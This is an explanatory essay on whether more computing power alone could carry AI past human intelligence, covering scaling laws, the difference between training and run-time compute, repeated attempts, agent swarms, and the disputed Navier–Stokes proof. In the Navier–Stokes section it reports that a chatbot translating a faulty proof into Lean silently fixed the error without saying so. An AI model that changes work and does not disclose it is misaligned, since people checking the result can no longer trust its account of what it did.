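# Could computing power alone carry AI past human intelligence? The scaling argument and the case from uneven abilities

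## The claim that computing power is enough

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people need intelligence to do, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. Over the past decade, AI systems have become more able as companies have devoted more computing power to them, and some people conclude that with enough computing power, AI will surpass human intelligence. Others accept that more computing power makes the systems better but think it improves some abilities far more than the rest, so that future systems will be superhuman in some respects and weak in others. The two sides are often arguing about different claims, because "computing power alone" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the others.

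### Training a model and running it

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed series of arithmetic steps that combine them with an input to produce an output. The parameters start out random, so the output is gibberish until training adjusts them. In training, the computer takes a stretch of text from a huge collection and splits it into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A formula then turns the probability it gave the actual next token into a single number, the loss, which is high when that probability was low. The computer works out which small change to each parameter would have lowered the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next stretch. A large model is trained on trillions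 of tokens this way.

The expense comes from the arithmetic. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, announced in May 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a whole day, so training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

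The effect of a falling loss is easiest to see when a model predicts text one character at a time. If the model gave probability *p* to the character that came next, its loss there is −log₂ *p* bits. A model that has learned nothing spreads its probability evenly over 256 possible characters, so its loss is 8 bits per character. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern Branwen, 2020) describes how the model improves as the loss falls. Once the model has learned that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space appears every five characters or so, the loss is about 5 bits. Learning spelling and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 the output sounds human for a few sentences at a time. People predicting the next character reach about 0.7 bits. Each reduction of a tenth of a bit takes more training than the one before it.

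Prediction is usually only the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, discussed this stage in an early 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He distinguished objective rewards, as in mathematics and programming, from more subjective ones that depend on people's judgement.

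When training ends, the company can run the model as often as it likes without changing its parameters, though each run also uses FLOP. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) anticipated this division between training and running in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He imagined big factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits inside a robot, which would work through the training material and then copy the result into many modest machines. A model therefore needs training compute once and run-time compute every time it is used, and a claim about "more compute" has to specify which of them would grow.

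### What "compute alone" can mean

In its most literal sense, "compute alone" means giving a finished system more hardware. The model stays the same, but it can answer sooner, reason at greater length, make many attempts at a problem, or work as thousands of copies. This is also the hardest version to defend as a route past human intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stipulates in *The Singularity* that a gain in speed with no other relevant change is not a gain in intelligence. That is open to dispute, since a person with a hundred years for every problem would solve some that others never do. But a defender still has to show how doing the same thinking faster could lead to thinking that was out of reach before.

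Another proposal is to keep the training recipe and scale it up, with more parameters, more text and more computation. The standard example is GPT-3, which was 117 times as large as its predecessor, GPT-2, but followed the same basic plan of predicting the next word. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, though nobody had designed it to do so. Branwen's "strong scaling hypothesis" generalises from such cases. It holds that once researchers have found an architecture (the arrangement of a network's calculations) that works at any size, they can train bigger and bigger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. His "weak" version, which he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, also involves very large networks, but holds that people must first invent the right algorithms piece by piece, as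 if rebuilding a brain one module at a time.

Writers define the "weak" and "strong" scaling hypotheses differently. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) use "weak" for the claim that a model's error falls along a regular curve as compute grows, and "strong" for the claim that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as the error falls. Confirming their weak hypothesis does not by itself confirm Branwen's.

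Finally, compute may be the main driver of progress while people keep improving the algorithms. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, that investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Multiplied together, these make roughly 11, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Chips and money account for a factor of less than 4. The remaining factor of 3 comes from researchers' work, counted as if it were extra hardware, so anyone who extrapolates the tenfold figure is assuming that the research continues.

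Amodei's own position falls somewhere between the last two. He still holds the view, which he called the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017, that clever new techniques matter very little. But he lists seven things that do matter, most of which somebody has to supply, and raw compute is only one of them. The others are the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two conditions that keep the arithmetic numerically stable.

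### Hardware as the pacemaker

Most early writers on machines smarter than humans did not think hardware would be enough. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". But he also wrote that people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to design the first such machine.

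John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held the opposite view, that computers were already fast enough. His student Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy half-jokingly estimated that AI still needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec's own struggles with robot vision led him to disagree. The computers of the early 1970s were far too slow for even the first steps of seeing, and he came to blame the field's long stagnation on the machines available to AI programs, which stayed at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990.

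The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, identified a weakness in this history. Moravec's examples of progress that kept step with hardware were chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they looked limited by processor speed, and had worked instead on problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge. The examples are therefore a biased sample, and they leave open whether better hardware would have helped as much in other fields. Moravec answered that most human intuition is unconscious and needs both enormous computation and enormous accumulated knowledge. Pressed further, he granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received a vast amount of computing power. In his own toy model, ten researchers with supercomputers have enough power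 for human-level AI six years earlier than a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations, but he doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in time. He defended only the claim that computer power is "the pacing factor", meaning that it drives progress.

People now cite Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) most readily for the view that compute is enough. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped only for a while. Meanwhile, others got better results with general methods that could use far more computation. He thinks two kinds of method can do this: search, which means trying a great many possibilities, and learning. He concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are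 ultimately the most effective".

Sutton's claim is that if two approaches compete for long enough while computation gets cheaper, the one that can use the computation will do better. This is a ranking of methods, and it doesn't establish how far ahead the winner will be or whether it will ever match humans across the full range of abilities. A method could beat every rival and still level off below human level. Sutton's cases also don't show that hardware is enough by itself. Programs beat the best human players at Go twenty years after chess, having learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. That technique played little part in the 1997 chess victory, and somebody had to see that it would work. Sutton comes closest to the stronger thesis, that computing power is enough, when he writes that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily". But he is describing how much computation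 the methods can use, and a method can keep using more computation indefinitely while the returns shrink.

Sutton also seems to disagree with the inference that others draw from him. Patel, who had interviewed him in 2025, paraphrased his objection to language models for Amodei, warning that Sutton might not put it that way. In Patel's version, a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. If so, the companies are scaling the wrong thing. Amodei conceded that there was a puzzle here, since no human reads trillions of words, but guessed that it would probably turn out not to matter.

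### The argument in three premises

With the meanings apart, the case for the claim can be set out so that each part is open to inspection.

1. More compute makes an AI system more able.
2. The supply of compute can grow far enough.
3. The gain reaches every ability that human intelligence comprises.

Therefore enough compute will carry AI past human intelligence.

The ability premise has the best evidence behind it, at least for larger training runs. Before GPT-3, Branwen had suspected that the curves were starting to bend and that growth beyond about 100 billion parameters would be hard to justify. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and stayed on the curve. But the argument also requires improvement to continue past the human level. Chalmers argues that it will if people reach human-level AI by an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. They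 would then soon have something more intelligent than any human. Some methods are not extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses, and copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent than the original. Chalmers thought machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers could improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. Only extending the process is a matter of compute. Chalmers considered software the bigger bottleneck and warned against using hardware trends to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

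Moravec tried to put a number on "far enough" in the supply premise. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. As a check, he pointed to Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 while running at about one thirtieth of that rate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Based on the price trends of the time, he expected home computers to reach the full rate before 2030.

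The estimate is rougher than its arithmetic suggests. Moravec's own figure had been 10¹² in the 1970s and 10¹³ in the 1980s. Anders Sandberg, another contributor to the 1998 commentary, instead counted signals between groups of brain cells and arrived at 10¹⁶. He also doubted that tissue as specialised as the retina can represent the rest of the brain. Better measurement would not solve another problem. Moravec's number is the computing power needed to *run* a program equal to the brain. It leaves out what it would take to find that program, whether by training or by thought, and without the program a computer as powerful as a brain would do nothing brain-like.

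The argument depends most on the breadth premise, which gets the least attention. Good built it into his definition with the word "all", while Branwen argues for it. He says that human writing bears traces of everything people know and do, so a model that predicted it perfectly would have to reproduce the reasoning behind it. Once the model has learned the easy regularities, the remaining loss comes from harder material, such as who is alive or dead in a story, what happens to ice cream in a freezer, and what one schemer at a dinner believes about another. On this argument, a model whose loss fell to the human level would be able to do everything that people do in text.

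Loss is an average over all text, so an ability that seldom affects the next character barely changes it. In one of Branwen's own examples, a model that always matches "he" and "she" to the right person has mastered something no human reader gets wrong, yet he reckons this is worth less than 0.02 bits per character. The average can therefore keep falling while some rare but important ability stays poor. Branwen recognized this risk. His reasons for doubt include that a model might go on absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning the abstract part, or that the necessary text might not exist. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin raise a related objection about method, which is that no test can refute a hypothesis that abilities will emerge without specifying which ones or when.

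### The argument from uneven abilities

Opponents of this claim accept that more compute makes AI systems more capable and that much more compute is coming.

1. Training strengthens an ability to the extent that the data and the rewards exercise it, so the same added compute raises some abilities a great deal and others only a little.
2. Human intelligence comprises abilities of both kinds.
3. So, as compute grows, a system will pass human level at some abilities while it is still below human level at others.
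4. Surpassing human intelligence, in the sense that people care about, takes the slow abilities as well as the fast ones.

Therefore more compute can yield a system far beyond any human at many tasks without yielding one that surpasses human intelligence.

As it stands, the argument from uneven abilities shows only that machines will take longer to match humans at some tasks than at others, which a defender of scaling can accept, as Moravec did. He pictured human competence as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. Computing power rises over this landscape like a slow flood, so machines' abilities are uneven along the way, but the water eventually covers the peaks too. To refute the claim that compute is enough, an opponent must add that for some ability, more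 compute stops bringing improvement, or brings it so slowly that no attainable supply would be enough to match humans.

Even Amodei, who is about as confident as anyone, has some doubt on this point. He gave 90 per cent odds that within ten years there would be what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. Apart from wars and corporate collapses, his remaining doubt concerned tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He reported that ability already transfers substantially from tasks a machine can check to tasks it cannot, but allowed that the transfer might remain partial. Patel replied that people do not improve so unevenly. In the precedent Amodei relies on, GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction and did not generalise well to other kinds of text. By his account, generalisation came only when training covered a broad sweep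 of the internet. If he is right, broad ability came from broad data, which additional computing power alone does not supply.

Chalmers had worked through the general form of the problem in 2010. If intelligence is many capacities rather than one, his argument requires a capacity that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, where a better programmer can build a still better one. Any other capacity will grow along with it only if the two are correlated, and a correlation that holds among humans need not hold among machines. He expected whatever we measure as intelligence to correlate well with calculation, perhaps, and less well with wisdom.

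He had two answers. The first was that the correlation needs to hold only for some type of machine that people could build and then keep improving, not for every possible machine. The second was that it is enough for the self-feeding capacity to bring the ability to *create* systems that have the other capacity. A machine with poor judgement that was superb at designing machines might still design a successor with good judgement. This second answer is the best reply available to the argument from uneven abilities, but it gives up the claim that computing power alone is enough, because new designs would have removed the weakness and computing power would have made possible the search that found them.

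## Running the same system on more computing power

The most literal version of the claim is that a finished model could surpass human intelligence if it were run, unchanged, on more hardware. Whether it could depends on what "surpass" means. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) distinguishes three possibilities. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists today, across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, by a margin like the one between people and chimpanzees. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, had made a simpler distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a human-equivalent mind running at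 very high speed weakly superhuman, and thought strong superhumanity would take more than speed.

More hardware supplies speed and numbers almost automatically, so the dispute is over whether enough of them can do the work of quality. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of machines over brains that grow with computing power:

- Input and output get faster. Language models already take in several books in seconds.
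- Internal processing gets faster, because the computer does each step sooner or does more steps side by side.
- Working memory grows, and so does the amount a system can memorise.
- A system can move to another computer, perhaps a more powerful one, and possibly while it is running.
- People can copy a system exactly, with everything in its memory, and start, stop or resume the copies as needed.
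- Copies can share what they experience at high bandwidth, including the adjustments to their parameters that each one's learning suggests.

Most of these are advantages of speed or number. A larger working memory comes closest to an advantage in quality, because a person may never find an argument too long to hold in mind at once. Copies that adjust their parameters are training again, so they fall outside the literal version of the claim. Genewein and colleagues also report a possible drawback, which they credit to N. Lawrence. People can communicate far less than they can think, so they have to compress their thoughts into abstractions. A machine that can transmit everything may never need to form abstractions.

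### A dog with a thousand years to think

Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. Walsh (2016) uses this example in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* to argue that speed alone does not bring intelligence, and that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, he adds, and he sees no clear reason to think that faster processing could replace them. He was arguing against runaway growth in machine intelligence, but he still expected AI to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years. Yampolskiy (2017) acknowledges this in *The Singularity May Be Near* while arguing against him.

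The argument works because a faster computer running the same program on the same input produces the same output sooner. A fast dog does only what a slow dog would have done eventually. More time wouldn't help dogs play chess, because lack of time isn't what stops them.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) offers two replies. One is that an AI system might surpass people in quality of thought by having more powerful mental representations. That may be true, but it concedes Walsh's point, because better representations would change the mind itself and not its speed. The better reply is that if engineers could copy a human brain in software, they could speed up a mind that can already play chess. The review cites Bostrom's claim that a machine might think up to a million times as fast as a human. At that rate, a year of thought would take about 32 seconds.

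A person with a thousand years could do things that a dog could not do in any amount of time, such as learning new mathematics, keeping notes, or giving up on a method and inventing another. Human brains have changed little since antiquity, yet people now solve problems that nobody in antiquity could have stated. So although the fast dog shows that speed is useless to a mind that lacks an ability altogether, speed may still help a mind that can build on its own earlier thinking. The question for a language model is how far it can do that. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so it has to build on text it has written and can reread.

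Thinking faster would not speed up the rest of the world. A biologist who thought a million times faster would spend most of the time waiting for cells to grow. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on organisms, economies or the weather would take just as long as they do now, unless a computer could simulate them precisely enough.

### If computing power had no limit

With unlimited hardware, one could run any program instead of the same system, and some very simple programs would become formidable. A chess program that followed every possible continuation to the end of the game would play perfectly given only the rules. To prove a theorem, a program could list every string of symbols, shortest first, and run each one through a proof checker. It would eventually find a proof if one exists, and otherwise run forever.

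This method improves slowly as computing power grows. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, each extra character multiplies the number of strings by 100, so a computer a hundred times as powerful finds proofs only one character longer. Genewein and colleagues write that brute force fails in virtually every non-toy domain, including chess. Progress has come from searching less, for instance by learning to estimate how good a position is without playing it out. Walsh adds that some problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case, however fast it runs. He also acknowledges that the worst cases often matter little in practice, where rules of thumb work well enough.

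Exhaustive search needs a test of success, even with unlimited hardware. The rules of chess define checkmate, and a proof checker can verify a proof, but nobody has a comparable test for a good novel. A computer that listed every possible 300-page book would include the best one but would have no way to identify it.

AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, also has to find out what kind of world it is in. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, each with its own rule for handing out rewards. Simpler environments start with more weight, and each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves its weight. After each observation, AIXI raises the weight of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the weight of the others. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward across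 all of them. Under that weighting, no agent can expect to earn more reward, so Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the upper end of the scale of machine intelligence.

No computer, however large, can run AIXI exactly, because the weights are uncomputable. Programs can approximate it, and more computing power improves them, though the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. AIXI also needs a reward signal, a decision about how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones, and experience. On average it makes fewer mistaken predictions than any other method, but it still makes some, because it starts with only the assumption that simple worlds are more likely than complicated ones.

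Simulating evolution would take the least insight, since natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how it works. A programmer with unlimited computing power could simulate a planet full of organisms and wait. Intelligence would have to help the organisms reproduce, because natural selection favors only traits that do. Someone would then have to find the intelligent organisms and interest them in human problems. The history of life on Earth does not show how many planets the programmer would have to simulate, because observers would find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are.

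Exhaustive search, AIXI and simulated evolution are all different programs from the finished model. They suggest that someone free to choose which program to run could get very far with computing power, but the literal version of the claim only allows running the same system on more of it.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Companies use extra run-time compute in more modest ways. The simplest is to let the model write at length before it answers. A language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, so it cannot solve a problem that takes more steps than that if it has to answer at once. When it writes out intermediate results, they become input for later tokens, and the calculation can continue as long as the text does. The model can also correct earlier mistakes, but any it misses can cause errors in the rest of the text. Genewein and colleagues count very long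 contexts and robust planning among the weaknesses of today's models.

Another way is to start again. A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so a second attempt at the same problem can take a different course. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

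1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 99 per cent after 459. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, it takes about a million attempts to reach 63 per cent. If the chance per attempt, *p*, is zero, as it is for a dog at a chessboard, the chance of success remains zero for any number of attempts, *k*.

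The formula counts a success whenever any attempt is right, but this is useful only if somebody can tell which attempt is right. Suppose 1 per cent of answers are right, and a checker passes all of them but also passes 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Then about half the answers it passes are wrong, and more attempts don't improve that proportion. Without a checker, people can take the most common answer, but an answer the model gives 1 per cent of the time will rarely be the most common.

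Groups of AI agents can produce research faster than people can check it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of ordinary coding agents to work in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, without giving them any scientific ideas to start from. Within weeks the agents had written so much that the researchers estimate a full review would take months. They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, and a computer has verified some of the proofs, but most of the output has not yet been reviewed.

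The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Copies of one model share all their parameters, so they tend to fail for the same reasons. How much this matters depends on how the chance of success varies between problems. In each of the following cases, a model that tries each of many problems once would be expected to solve 1 per cent of them.

| How the chances are spread | Solved after 1 attempt each | Solved after 100 attempts each |
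|---|---|---|
| Every problem has a 1% chance | 1% | 63% |
| Half have a 2% chance, half have none | 1% | 43% |
| One in a hundred is certain, the rest have none | 1% | 1% |

A test with a single attempt per problem cannot distinguish these cases, so it cannot predict what more attempts would achieve.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has published some data on repeated attempts. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of such problems, picked the ones he thought hardest and most interesting from 652 that were still unsolved. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so a right answer was easy to recognise.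 Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

Four of the five models solved none of the 68, and the fifth, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 2. The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and various set-ups, and brought the total to 5. The benchmark run had cost roughly $20,000 and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, so spending rose about elevenfold while the number of solutions rose two and a half times. One of the three additional solutions came during the benchmark run, but the researchers did not count it towards the score because it had cost $405. They discovered this after correcting the software, which had been calculating Astra's costs at a cheaper model's prices.

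The successes were very unevenly spread. Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on five conjectures and in none of 172 attempts on 56 others, each of which it tried between two and five times. Of the five it solved, it succeeded on one in all 6 attempts, on another in all 4, on a third in 2 of 4, and on the last two in 1 of 3 each. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about 7 per cent, the probability of those 172 failures would be around two in a million. This figure is rough because the researchers had no fixed plan for how often to try each conjecture, but the results clearly resemble the bottom row of the table more than the top one.

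The 172 failed attempts don't show that the remaining conjectures were hopeless. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, all 172 would still fail about 18 per cent of the time. At that rate, a hundred attempts at each conjecture would be expected to settle more than half of them, at a cost of about $6 million based on the average so far of roughly $1,100 an attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom would like someone to measure systematically how the number of solutions grows with the number of attempts and the budget for each. Their own extra runs changed both at once, so they cannot separate the effect of trying again from the effect of thinking longer.

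On a first look, Astra's six solutions to one conjecture contained three distinct arguments, and its four solutions to another also contained three. In some of its failed attempts, Astra may have found the mathematics but failed to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise, mainly because it relied on a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

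Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. So about a dozen conjectures that Astra had failed to solve at least once were solved within two months. That is a reason to doubt that more attempts by Astra were all they needed, though the page does not show how much computing power the later solutions took.

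### Ten thousand agents

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment. Agents working in parallel can divide up a problem and share what they find, as well as make independent attempts. Genewein and colleagues write that extra copies would not make any one of them more intelligent, but that a large organisation of them might be much more capable than its members. They also set the bar for superintelligence at the level of a group, requiring a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

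The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that running more AI agents will produce superintelligence. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) argues that more agents solve many problems sooner, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. Naam plots the gains measured in experiments beside those that forecasters assume when they predict an intelligence explosion, scaling each curve so that the gain from one agent to ten equals one unit. At a hundred agents, the measured gains are already far below the assumed ones. At a billion, they are lower by orders of magnitude, but going from a hundred agents to a billion extends the curves by a factor of ten million, and Naam admits that he has less experimental data than he would like. He also cites OpenAI figures showing that researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.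 Those figures concern AI use in general, and a shortage of hardware for the experiments could explain part of the gap. The blogger Noah Smith, who republished the article, wondered how much this matters while the underlying models keep improving.

The best-known achievement of a swarm, or large group of agents, concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long asked whether the speed of a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time, and the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents working at once proved that it can, 88 hours after the first agents started. They produced about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean. The proof covers the versions of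 the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, but Gusev and Bernal Neira note that most people mean the versions without one. Outside estimates of what a customer would have paid for the run range from several million dollars to $22 million, a figure that *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) attributes to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

OpenAI changed the model and guided the agents during this work, so it was not a test of one system on more hardware. The agents used an internal model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than Astra, and staff replaced it with a further-trained version partway through. Staff also gave different groups different versions of the problem. When nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, staff moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution to work from.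 Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. OpenAI does not report running the same model on the same problem with one agent or a hundred, so people outside the company can't tell how much the thousands of additional agents contributed.

The origin of the ideas is also disputed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on similar problems with AI systems for about a year, and Buckmaster says OpenAI started after hearing of their progress. OpenAI confirms that a rumour prompted its effort, but says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication.

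The Clay Institute said on September 11 that the problem "has apparently been settled", and that it would evaluate the result without hurry. Lean has accepted the formal version of the proof, but that does not show that the 166-page paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen explain why in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), using a small example. They gave a chatbot a true statement about a polynomial with a faulty proof and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The chatbot returned a valid proof, having corrected the error without saying so. OpenAI's paper and its Lean code also differ. One estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the code needs five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the paper's own argument is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach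 to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can break down with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026) reports that the proof depends on an unreleased numerical certificate, and that nobody outside the team has confirmed that the Lean code states the real problem.

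## What a larger training run buys

The gains from running a finished model on more hardware depend on what the model learned in training. A company can instead use the hardware for training, with the same method but a larger model and more data. It can predict fairly well how far the loss will fall, but has much less idea what the new model will be able to do.

### A straight line with a shallow slope

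Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Amodei, then at OpenAI, guided the project. The shape of the network hardly mattered: one with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. What mattered was the number of parameters, the amount of text and the computing power, and the loss fell along the same kind of curve for each. For computing power the curve is

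*L* = (*C*₀ / *C*)⁰·⁰⁵

Here *L* is the average loss per token, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and *C* is the training compute. *C*₀ is the compute at which the formula gives a loss of 1. Kaplan and colleagues put it at 310 million petaflop/s-days, about 85,000 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The value of *C*₀ depends on how the researchers split text into tokens, so the exponent, 0.05, is the informative part. The formula assumes that the developer has plenty of text and picks the best model size for the budget.

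Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. Halving the loss means multiplying compute by a factor *x* where *x*⁰·⁰⁵ = 2, so *x* is 2²⁰, or just over a million.

On a graph with powers of ten on both axes, the formula is a straight line. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in it, but they noted that it must flatten out before the loss reaches zero, because text is never perfectly predictable. No amount of intelligence would let a reader be certain of the next word in a stranger's letter.

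### How far the loss can fall

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. Two are the multiplication and addition that involve the parameter when the model calculates its prediction, and the other four are used to calculate how to change the parameters. A model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens therefore needs about 6*ND* FLOP. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches its actual training run.

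A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model about 5.5 times as large but used only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens and compared it with Gopher, which had used about the same compute for 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

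Kaplan's team went wrong partly in how they set the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters. Developers normally lower this rate during a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run and took their results for shorter training from partway through, before the rate had come down. This made training on less text look worse than it is. Most of their models were also very small.

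Hoffmann's work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed *training* budget. A company that expects heavy use may train a smaller model on much more text, because the smaller model is cheaper to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues also gave the loss a floor:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

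*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The next term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by limited training text. The researchers fitted the formula to their data and reported *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

When the developer divides the compute optimally, *N* grows in proportion to *C* raised to the power β/(α + β), and *D* to *C* raised to the power α/(α + β). Both penalties then shrink at the same rate, with an exponent of αβ/(α + β). With the published values, that exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or 0.154. Halving the part of the loss above the floor therefore takes about 90 times the compute (2 to the power 1/0.154).

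The published values were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of Hoffmann's graphs and fitted the formula again. Justifying the original, narrow error bars would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The original formula also implied 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. One of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit even worse. The corrected formula has a higher floor and larger exponents, and it agrees with the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

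| Formula | What halves | Exponent of compute | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | The whole loss | 0.050 | About 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | The loss above a floor of 1.69 | 0.154 | About 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | The loss above a floor of 1.82 | 0.178 | About 49 times |

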